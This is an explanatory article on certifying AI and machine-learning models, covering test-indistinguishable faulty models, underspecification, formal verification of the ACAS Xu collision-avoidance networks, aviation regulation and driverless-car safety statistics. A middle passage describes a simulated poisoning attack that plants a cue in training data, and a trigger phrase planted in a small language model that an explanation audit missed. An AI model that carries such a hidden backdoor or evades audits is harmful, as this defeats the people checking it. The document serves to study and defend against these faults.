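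Other results on whether explanations help clinicians are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured their effect on clinicians' performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

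*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) partly accounts for the differences. An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people information about the right answer that they don't already have. The paper applies this test to earlier experiments. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions when they had to detect deception. When they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, most explanations gave them almost no new information, and their performance barely changed. Researchers could run this test on a small group before building explanations into a product.

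All these studies concern people who use predictions one at a time, whereas the pneumonia researchers searched a whole model for faults before anyone used it. The evidence on this kind of inspection consists mostly of individual discoveries. For example, *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Staff or relatives probably call a priest when they already expect a death, so the model would become less reliable if visiting habits changed.

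After-the-fact methods are less suited to this kind of search. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested them on models trained on data with deliberately planted misleading signals. The methods could reveal a model's reliance on a signal if the signal was visible and the person already knew to look for it. They could not reliably reveal reliance on an unknown signal, which is what the pneumonia researchers feared.

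Doctors may not look for faulty patterns themselves. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that many users never want to look at the model and prefer a red, yellow or green light. If they don't look, developers and the clinicians who work with them have to find the patterns before hospitals use the model.

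## Two models that no output test can tell apart

The asthma pattern affected the pneumonia model's predictions for held-out patients, so people could have noticed it by comparing predictions for patients with and without asthma. Other faults don't change any predictions in the test data. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Nataliya Shakhovska, Ivan Izonin and Stergios-Aristoteles Mitoulis prove that a sound model and a faulty one can have identical test results but behave very differently in use. They call this the separation theorem.

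### Building the pair

The proof relies on an input that is zero for every case in the test data. Take an invented model that estimates a patient's risk of infection from three inputs: degrees of fever above 37°C (x₁), whether the patient has a cough (x₂, which is 1 or 0), and whether the hospital's new analyser processed the blood sample (x₃, also 1 or 0). The analyser hasn't arrived yet, so x₃ is 0 for all past patients. Two versions of the model calculate a score and convert it to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)):

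Model A: score = −3 + 1.5x₁ + x₂ + 0x₃

Model B: score = −3 + 1.5x₁ + x₂ − 4x₃

| Patient | Fever (x₁) | Cough (x₂) | Both models, old analyser | Model A, new analyser | Model B, new analyser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 82% | 82% | 8% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 12% | 12% | 0.2% |

For past patients, the extra term in Model B is −4 × 0, so the two models give each patient the same probability. Accuracy, AUC, calibration and net benefit depend only on the patients' inputs, their true outcomes and the model's outputs, so they are also the same for both models, however many of these patients the hospital tests.

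When the new analyser arrives, Model B predicts an 8% risk of infection for patient 2, who has a temperature of 40°C. A doctor who treats when the risk is 10% or more would withhold the antibiotic.

An attacker could create Model B on purpose, but ordinary training could also produce it. Many models start with random weights, and training changes a weight only if the change improves the fit. If x₃ is always zero in the training data, changing its weight would not affect the fit, so the weight would stay at its random starting value unless the developer also penalises large weights.

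Shakhovska and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data. Both models were 82.4% accurate in testing. Once the unused input became active, the sound model's accuracy stayed at 82.4% but the faulty one's fell to 40.9%.

### Conformal coverage

The theorem also applies to conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds for any model, however poor. The procedure below follows *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

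The developer sets aside, say, 500 fresh cases and records how far the model's probability for the right answer fell short of 1 in each. If the model gave an infected patient a 73% risk, the shortfall is 0.27. The developer sorts the shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the 451st. If that shortfall is 0.70, the set for each new patient includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with a 60% risk gets both "infected" and "not infected", while a patient with an 82% risk gets only "infected".

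If a new patient comes from the same source as the 500, that patient's shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the order. It has a 451/501, or 90%, chance of being among the first 451, in which case the set contains the right answer. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its sets include too many answers to be useful.

Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the right answer. Because it is an average, a model could have 90% coverage if its sets always contained the right answer for adults and never did for children, and children were a tenth of the patients. The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from the earlier ones. Models A and B have the same shortfalls on past patients, so their sets and coverage are also the same. But with the new analyser, Model B's set for patient 2 contains only "not infected".

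### What a tester can detect

Testers who see only the inputs, outcomes and outputs for the test cases cannot do better than chance at telling Model A from Model B. Both models produce the same evidence, so a method that raises an alarm about Model B 5% of the time also raises one about Model A 5% of the time.

Shakhovska and colleagues therefore propose to certify how the model computes its answers as well. They measure how strongly the output responds to each input and compare this profile with a trusted reference. For simple models like A and B, the profile is the size of each weight: a = (1.5, 1, 0) for Model A and b = (1.5, 1, 4) for Model B. The distance between the profiles is

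S = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|) = 1 − 3.25 / √(3.25 × 19.25) ≈ 0.59.

S is 0 when the weights are in the same proportions. The proposed limit is 0.20, so Model B would fail if Model A were the reference.

According to the paper, buyers who can't see inside a model can't certify it against such faults under the theorem's conditions. It suggests that vendors allow audits or deposit the weights with a third party. But a buyer who can send the model any input has more information than the theorem assumes. Changing the analyser (x₃) from 0 to 1 for patient 2 lowers Model B's answer from 82% to 8%. The buyer can recognise this as a fault without knowing whether the patient was infected, because the choice of analyser shouldn't affect the risk.

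This works if the buyer thinks of varying the right input. With three inputs that is easy, but a fault may depend on a three-word phrase, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion of those. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a worst-case limit. Suppose dangerous inputs make up a share ε of all inputs and follow no pattern that a tester could use. Then the probability that m tests find one is at most mε, even if the tester chooses each test after seeing the earlier results. If one input in a million is dangerous, 1,000 tests have at most a 0.1% chance of finding one. Many real faults are easier to find because engineers can use what they know, such as the fact that hospitals replace their analysers. For some models, engineers can also prove how the model behaves over a whole range of inputs without testing each one.

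### Inputs that are almost always zero

Few real inputs are constant, so Shakhovska and colleagues also prove a version of the result for inputs that vary little. The less the input varies in the test data, the closer the two models' test results must be, although their weights remain just as different. In a simulation, the two models' coverage differed by less than half a percentage point when the input's standard deviation was 0.1 or less, but the gap between their profiles stayed near 0.4.

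In the hospital example, if one past patient in 1,000 had x₃ = 1, the two models' accuracies could differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. A tester could now detect the fault, but only with many cases. Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 2,996 random tests for a 95% chance of including even one case with a condition this rare, and one case would hardly be enough to establish a pattern.

The condition may be much more common in use. Let δ be its share of cases in use, and let L be the amount by which the fault raises the error rate in those cases. Srivastava proves that after m random tests, any estimate of the error rate in use will be off by an average of at least

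δL(1 − ε)ᵐ / 4

for one of the two models. With 1,000 tests, ε = 0.1%, δ = 50% and L = 60 percentage points, the error is at least 2.8 points. Hoeffding's margin of 4.3 points doesn't cover this error, because the cases in use come from a different source. More tests help only if they include the rare condition.

### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in a "competence envelope", the range of conditions in which a model's coverage and profile are both acceptable. These conditions include how much the data have changed, how many training cases were available, whether someone has tampered with the data and how limited the hardware is. In their experiments, a model is inside the envelope if its coverage is at least 88% and S is at most 0.20.

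Their main data were 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. A logistic regression predicted from the text whether people would forward a message often or rarely. The researchers trained it on messages from January 2026, using five sizes of training set, and tested it on each month from January to May. Only four of the 25 combinations of training-set size and month were inside the envelope, those with the two largest training sets in January and February. With 2,400 training messages, coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May. S fell from 0.33 with 300 training messages to 0.13 with 4,000. Coverage also fell over time, and S fell with more training data, on 36,642 Reddit posts about the climate and for four other types of model.

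The researchers conclude that the two measures detect different problems, since coverage responds mainly to change over time and S to a lack of data. Part of this result follows from the design, because they trained each model once and kept its weights fixed, so S could not change from month to month. In January, accuracy was 72% with 300 training messages and 87% with 4,000, so accuracy also revealed the lack of data.

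Another experiment simulated an attack in which the attacker adds a rare cue to some of the popular training messages, so that the model learns to associate the cue with popularity. The attacker can then add the cue to any message to make the model predict that people will forward that message.

| Share of popular training messages with the cue | Accuracy | Coverage | S | Unpopular messages that the cue makes seem popular |
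|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 89.9% | 0.10 | 27.9% |
| 35% | 78.5% | 89.6% | 0.12 | 76.8% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 89.9% | 0.18 | 88.4% |

Accuracy rose because the validation messages also contained the cue. When the researchers instead measured coverage on clean messages, as the theorem assumes, coverage stayed at about 90% while the attack became just as effective.

S rose with the strength of the attack but never reached the limit of 0.20, so the envelope would have accepted a model that the attacker almost fully controlled. A clean model trained on 2,400 messages also had an S of 0.18, so no other limit could have separated the two. The individual weights were more informative. Half of the 20 features whose influence grew most came from the cue, and a person reading that list might have recognised the problem. But access to a model's internals does not guarantee detection. When the researchers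 planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, they audited its explanations on clean messages and did not find the phrase.

The paper also proposes a monitor that estimates a model's error rate in use without knowing the right answers. The rank correlation between its readings and the true error was 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit, but each figure rests on only five periods. Random orderings would correlate at least as strongly about 18% of the time for Telegram and 4% for Reddit. On Telegram, the reading peaked in March, while the error kept rising from 28% to 35% by May. The supplementary material also describes these readings as the model's average uncertainty, which is measured from its outputs. The correlations therefore don't support the case for inspecting the model's internals.

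### When a different profile is harmless

Two models can have very different weights and still agree on every possible patient. Suppose each record contains a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, rescaled so that the two inputs are always equal. One model puts all its weight on the Celsius input, and another puts the same weight on the Fahrenheit input. The models always give the same answer, even though S is 1, the largest possible distance. An alarm based on S would be false unless one of the two inputs later failed.

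It can be hard to tell which kind of alarm has occurred. When Shakhovska and colleagues removed the 70% of weights closest to zero, as engineers might do to fit a model on a small device, S rose to 0.26 while coverage was still 88%. They describe this as the profile detecting damage before coverage did. The rise in S could also be a false alarm about a smaller model that still worked.

The certificate also needs a reference that people already trust. In the attack experiment, this was the profile of a model trained on clean data, but anyone who had that model could use it instead of the suspect one. A reference is more useful when a developer updates an approved model and wants to know what changed. A new model may have no reference, in which case someone has to judge its weights directly, as Caruana's team did with asthma.

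### How often ordinary training produces such pairs

The theorem proves that these pairs exist, but not that they are common. Earlier experiments suggest that ordinary training often produces milder versions of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases but may behave differently elsewhere. The asthma pattern was a different problem, because any accurate model trained on those records would probably have learned it.

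Their simplest example is an epidemic. At first, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If the rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the early data as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2. Yet the standard epidemic model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. More data from the early weeks can't show which is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious could.

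D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in larger models by repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which use chosen or altered inputs to check whether a model meets a particular requirement. Some stress tests compare results between groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others change the whole test set, for example by using pictures from a new camera. A third kind changes one detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the analyser used for patient 2, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

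Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the normal pictures did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The seed mattered much less on ordinary photographs of objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

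The researchers found similar differences in models closer to practical use. They trained 100 versions of an early language model to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, but some versions relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between each version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

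Ten models that detected eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the unfamiliar camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain all of the extra variation.

In another case, researchers tested models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records by altering the recorded time of day and removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, more for some models than for others. When two models differed only in their random seed, these alterations mostly changed their decisions about different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary held-out cases. A hospital could therefore require a model to ignore the time without losing accuracy on those cases.

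### Later experiments and the limits of stress tests

A recent experiment suggests that such differences can arise early in training and remain hidden. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. The models' final training losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then trained each model to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. Each training example used four cities, either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Median accuracy on new examples of this kind was 89%, but on examples that mixed the two regions, each model's best accuracy fell between 7% and 50%.

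The cause was how the models represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two weak models to copy a strong model's internal representation, their accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy the strong model's outputs made the outputs more alike but left accuracy at about 7%. This supports the claim that similar outputs can hide important differences. But the task was artificial, and checking the models' internals before the second stage of training only partly predicted which would succeed. The top 10% of models on that check included 7 of the 15 that later did well.

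Underspecification also weakens comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines claims that one medical-imaging method outperforms another. If underspecification adds variation of about one percentage point, a claimed advantage of about 1% is very likely to be false, however large the test set is. A larger test set gives a more precise measurement of a particular model, but training again with the same method could produce a better or worse one.

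Stress tests can reveal differences between models that leaderboard scores don't show. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested medical models by removing images, changing question formats and using misleading answer options. Models with similar leaderboard scores responded very differently.

A simulated change is useful only if it resembles what happens in practice. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tested this resemblance by altering chest X-rays to simulate a different scanner or a patient of the other sex, then comparing the results with those from real images. The simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every scanner comparison and in 83% of the comparisons by sex. Predicting the direction is enough to warn a hospital about a new scanner, but the decision whether to keep using the model also depends on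 the size of the fall.

Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues found that the language models' results on different tests were mostly weakly correlated, so each requirement needs its own test. The results also apply only to the trained model that was tested, not to every model with the same design, so a developer who retrains the model has to run the tests again, even if only the seed has changed.

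## Collision avoidance in aircraft: proving properties of a network

A stress test can reveal a fault only on the inputs someone tries. For some small networks, engineers can instead prove how the network behaves on every input in a region. Much of this research uses a collision-avoidance system for drones.

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). Once a second, it takes in seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous instruction. It then gives one of five instructions. Four are turns to the left or right, at either 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong), and the fifth, "clear of conflict", means no turn is needed.

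The collision avoidance system's designers calculated a score for each possible instruction in millions of situations and stored the scores in a table. Even with entries removed, the table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for the computers that regulators have certified for aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) therefore trains a 2.4 MB neural network to approximate the table.

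### Where the errors fall

The network's instruction differed from the table's in 2.02% of 120 million situations, or about 2.4 million. The best two instructions often have similar scores, so even a small error can change which one ranks first. When Julian and colleagues trained a network to minimise the average squared error of the scores, it reproduced the table's turning instructions only 72–74% of the time. A larger penalty for errors that could change the best instruction raised this to 90–94%.

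An overall average can hide such errors because many situations need no turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five later networks with the table. The networks matched it in 92–99% of situations that needed no turn, but in only 57–70% of those that did. If 95% of all situations needed no turn, the first of these networks would match the table in 96% of situations overall but differ from it in more than 40% of those that needed a turn. The table in this comparison has about 450 million situations, so the networks were probably trained on a different version, which may explain some of the disagreement.

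In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the chance of a near collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the first network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table, so differing from the table does not always make a network worse. The network may do better because its output varies smoothly between the table's entries, whereas the table uses the nearest entry. But this also means the network accepts infinitely many inputs, more than any simulation can cover.

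### Proving a property by hand

A property is a claim that every input in a certain region leads to an allowed output. To check it, a solver searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that leads to a forbidden output. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

The networks for ACAS Xu are built from units called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The invented network below has two of them. Its input x is the distance to an intruder in kilometres, and it orders a turn if y is above zero:

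y = 1 − 4 × ReLU(x − 1) + 8 × ReLU(x − 1.5).

The property is that the network orders a turn at every distance from 0 to 3 km. Tests at 0, 1, 2 and 3 km give y = 1, 1, 1 and 5, so the network passes them all. A proof covers each combination of units being on or off (output zero). Within each combination, y is a linear function of distance.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Distances | y | Can y be zero or less? |
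|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 1 km | 1 | No |
| On | Off | 1 to 1.5 km | 5 − 4x | Yes, from 1.25 km |
| On | On | 1.5 to 3 km | 4x − 7 | Yes, up to 1.75 km |
| Off | On | None | – | No |

At 1.5 km, y is −1 and the network does not order a turn, so the property is false. Suppose the developer retrains the network and the weight of −4 becomes −1. The second and third formulas become 2 − x and 7x − 10, so the lowest value of y is 0.5. The property then holds at every distance in the region, even though most of them have not been tested.

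Two units give four on/off combinations, but 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids checking most of them. It treats each unit's input and output as separate numbers that may temporarily be inconsistent. It first solves the linear equations and then repairs the inconsistencies, splitting a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only if it needs repeated repairs. It also tracks the range of values each unit can take. If the region in the example were 0 to 1 km, both units would always be off, so neither would need splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, the solver often needed to split only about 10% of the units. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

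### What the solver found

Katz and colleagues checked an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous instructions and nine times until loss of vertical separation. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. They tested ten properties, including these six:

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
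| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: order a turn | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder close and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turns | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | False | 11 hours |

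They proved the other four. The counterexample to the last property in the table was a real fault, because the network's output there differed from that of the original lookup table. Simulations had already suggested the problem, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. But they decided that the 35 failures of the second property were acceptable, because the system is strongly biased towards repeating its previous instruction. A counterexample can therefore reveal a mistake in the property instead of the network.

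A proof covers only the range of inputs specified for it. The proof for an intruder straight ahead applies only when the intruder is about 460 to 550 metres away and within 3.4 degrees of the drone's heading, and both aircraft are flying faster than 1,050 km/h. Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not fully guarantee a correct answer.

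Even the original table violates some of these properties. Boniol and colleagues found that it satisfies the rule about an intruder on the left when the previous instruction was "clear of conflict", which is the case Katz's team checked, but not always when it was a right turn, so someone has to decide whether the table or the rule is wrong.

The drone may not need a neural network. Boniol and colleagues turned the table into binary decision diagrams, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions that share repeated branches. These give exactly the same instructions as the table but need less than 3 MB for each previous instruction, compared with 944 MB. They don't store the scores, so they can't yet handle several intruders at once. For a single intruder, they remove the approximation error that made the networks hard to trust, much as Rudin's readable models remove the need to explain a black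 box.

### From one instruction to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties is about a single output, but a flight consists of many instructions, each of which changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. Verifying the network alone is called open-loop verification, and verifying the network and aircraft together is called closed-loop verification. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof for the 45 networks.

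They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet (150 metres) of each other with no vertical separation. They worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, to find the situations that could have led to it. If a path back from a collision reached a point where the aircraft were more than 18.5 km apart, beyond the system's range, the system had failed to prevent that collision. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, to keep the number of cases finite.

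The analysis divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and usually found a path to a collision within a minute. The aircraft still collided when the encounters were replayed without rounding, even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed.

In one encounter, the network ordered a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that ordering the turn sooner or adding an instruction not to turn could fix this. In another, the intruder approached from behind and the drone was already moving out of its path, but the network turned the drone back. In a third, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction changed from −180 to 180 degrees, which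 are the same direction but at opposite ends of the network's input range.

In the first encounter, the network would have satisfied a property that required a turn, but the aircraft still collided. A wrong instruction may also do no harm if the network corrects it a second later. Proving properties of single outputs is therefore not enough to show that a flight is safe, and it is not always necessary.

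Random simulation would have missed some of these collisions. For aircraft at the same height, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters. The fastest drone to collide in 150 million such encounters was flying at about 500 km/h, but the backward search found a collision at 970 km/h. These numbers don't measure the risk in real airspace, because the simulations made every speed and angle in the system's range equally likely. Bak and Tran also didn't analyse the original table, which might have led to some of the same collisions.

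The system has been proved safe if the drone flies at 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, though few drones fly that fast. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, so an aircraft would have to use that version for the proof to cover it.

### Larger networks and camera images

The rounding method works because the networks have few inputs. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, too many to run a network on each one. Solvers have improved since 2017, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. However, someone must still specify the property for the solver to check.

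For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is straight ahead" is a range of distances and angles. If a network takes camera images as input, an engineer would like to prove that it reports an aircraft whenever one is in the picture. This requires a mathematical definition of every pattern of pixels that shows an aircraft, in any light or weather. Nobody has such a definition, which is why developers train a network on examples.

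Engineers can check a network for local robustness, meaning that no small change to a particular input changes the network's instruction. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network at five points. At three of them, they proved that changing each input value by up to 0.1, on the network's internal scale, never changed the instruction. At the other two, a change of up to 0.05 could change the instruction, but a change of up to 0.025 could not.

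Such a proof would show that a network's answer for one photograph is stable, but not that it is correct. Stability also isn't always desirable. Near the point where a drone should begin to turn, a small change in distance should change the instruction, so people have to choose an acceptable limit for each input.

### Overriding the network

If engineers can't prove that a network is always right, they can add a runtime monitor, a simpler program that checks the network's output during flight and can override it. Boniol and colleagues describe "safety nets" for ACAS Xu, which keep parts of the original table and use them where the network is unreliable. The networks alone need about 0.5 MB for each of the five previous instructions, and adding a safety net raises this to at least 65 MB. The total for all five would be at least 325 MB, above the 120 MB that Julian's team considered small enough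 for older aircraft computers.

A monitor also needs a reliable sign of danger and a safe alternative. A monitor that checked only whether the network had output a turn command would have accepted the network's response to the fast intruder. A better monitor would calculate whether the drone could still escape, but that requires assumptions about what the intruder might do next. A monitor that relied on the original table would also repeat any of the table's mistakes.

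### What regulators ask for

Engineers normally certify aircraft software by breaking general requirements down into detailed ones that they can check in the program, but a network's weights don't correspond to requirements in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) therefore wants evidence about the data and the learning process as well as the finished model, an approach called learning assurance.

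Under EASA's approach, an applicant describes what the system is for and the conditions in which it will operate (its operational domain). The applicant then shows that the data represent those conditions and that the model performs well enough on new cases and when its inputs are disturbed. EASA also asks about unusual conditions, the role of people, and how the operator will detect problems after the system enters service. It expects more evidence when the risk is higher or people rely more on the system. Proofs like those for ACAS Xu could supply part of this evidence, but they would not show, for example, that a pilot has time to respond to an alert.

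Whether a system is safe can depend on its operational domain. In the encounter with the fast intruder, the drone might have escaped if the system had had a longer range, or the developer could have excluded such slow drones from the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a method.

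EASA's first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not responded to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released draft guidance on Level 3 systems, which can act with little or no human intervention, and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

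The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out a more general approach in a 2024 roadmap. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The ACAS Xu networks are fixed, which makes them easier to certify because a proof about the network remains valid during use. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, also plan regular leadership reviews of their work on certification and flight-deck automation.

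### "Guaranteed safe" AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose applying this kind of proof to much more capable AI by combining three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex, co-wrote the paper.

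Bak and Tran's analysis has the same three parts on a small scale: the equations of flight, the rule that aircraft stay 500 feet apart, and the backward search. It found dangerous encounters that random simulation had missed, which is a good reason to use such methods. But its world model included only two aircraft, one of which never turned.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about a model of the world, and that nobody can model the human body or society accurately enough to prove that an AI won't cause serious harm. Supporters can answer that a world model may be deliberately cautious. For a drone, it could allow the intruder to make any turn an aircraft can make. But the verifier can then prove less. As Bak and Tran note, no system can guarantee safety from a faster aircraft that is trying to cause a collision.

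The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems with few inputs, well-understood physics and a harm that people can define precisely. Better automated provers would reduce the resources the verifier needs, but people would still have to justify the world model and the specification.

Where no equations exist, developers could train a world model on data, but they would then need evidence that the model is good enough to act on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone can't provide that evidence. One reason is that a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model overrates. If a model is right about 99 of 100 routes but shows a blocked shortcut as clear, a planner looking for the shortest route will choose the blocked one.

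Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, suggest certifying only the parts of a world model that matter for a task. They prove that an agent that is less than optimal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently complex goal, so they examine one step at a time, such as whether a robot's grip will hold. They give the agent a choice between goals that require different numbers of successes, and infer from its choices what probability of success it expects. If the true probability is P, their limit on the error in this estimate is

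1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

where n is the greatest number of stages in a test goal and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. With n = 50, δ = 5% and P = 80%, the estimate is within about two percentage points of the truth.

The guarantee is precise, but the proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its surroundings and that these have a finite number of states. The certification procedure also needs the true probability as an input, so someone must already know how often the grip holds before they can certify that the agent has learned it.

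## Driverless cars: miles driven and the safety case

The drone's collision-avoidance system takes in seven numbers, but a driverless car works from camera images and other sensor readings, so proof covers little of what it does. Developers rely mostly on tests and driving records.

### Detection scores and crashes

A driverless car typically uses learned models to find the people and vehicles around it and to predict where they will go. A planner then decides how to steer and brake. Developers can score the models on recorded drives, for example by the share of pedestrians they detect or the average distance between predicted and actual positions.

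A detector's accuracy score doesn't show how often the car will crash. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and 100 pedestrians are each in view for ten seconds, which makes 10,000 sightings. A detector that finds 99% of them misses 100. If it misses each pedestrian once, it loses each of them for only a tenth of a second, and the car still has time to react. If all 100 misses are of the same pedestrian, it never detects that person, and the car may hit them.

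Early detection may also fail to prevent a collision. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing the car's path.

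As with the drone, the car's actions also change the situations it faces next. A recording shows how people reacted to the car that made it. If new software brakes later, a pedestrian who crossed in the recording might wait, or the driver behind might have less time to stop. A crash rate therefore has to come from actual driving or from a simulation that includes these reactions.

### How many miles are enough

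Fatal crashes are rare, so it takes a lot of driving to measure how often they happen. If a car causes deaths at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). To rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

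One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 578 million. Driving these distances would only show that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human one. To measure a rate of that size to within 20%, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

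The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but companies often update their software. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, split equally among ten software versions. The record of the latest version alone rules out only death rates above about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. If an update made the car four times as deadly as a human driver, there would be an 80% chance of no deaths in the next five million miles.

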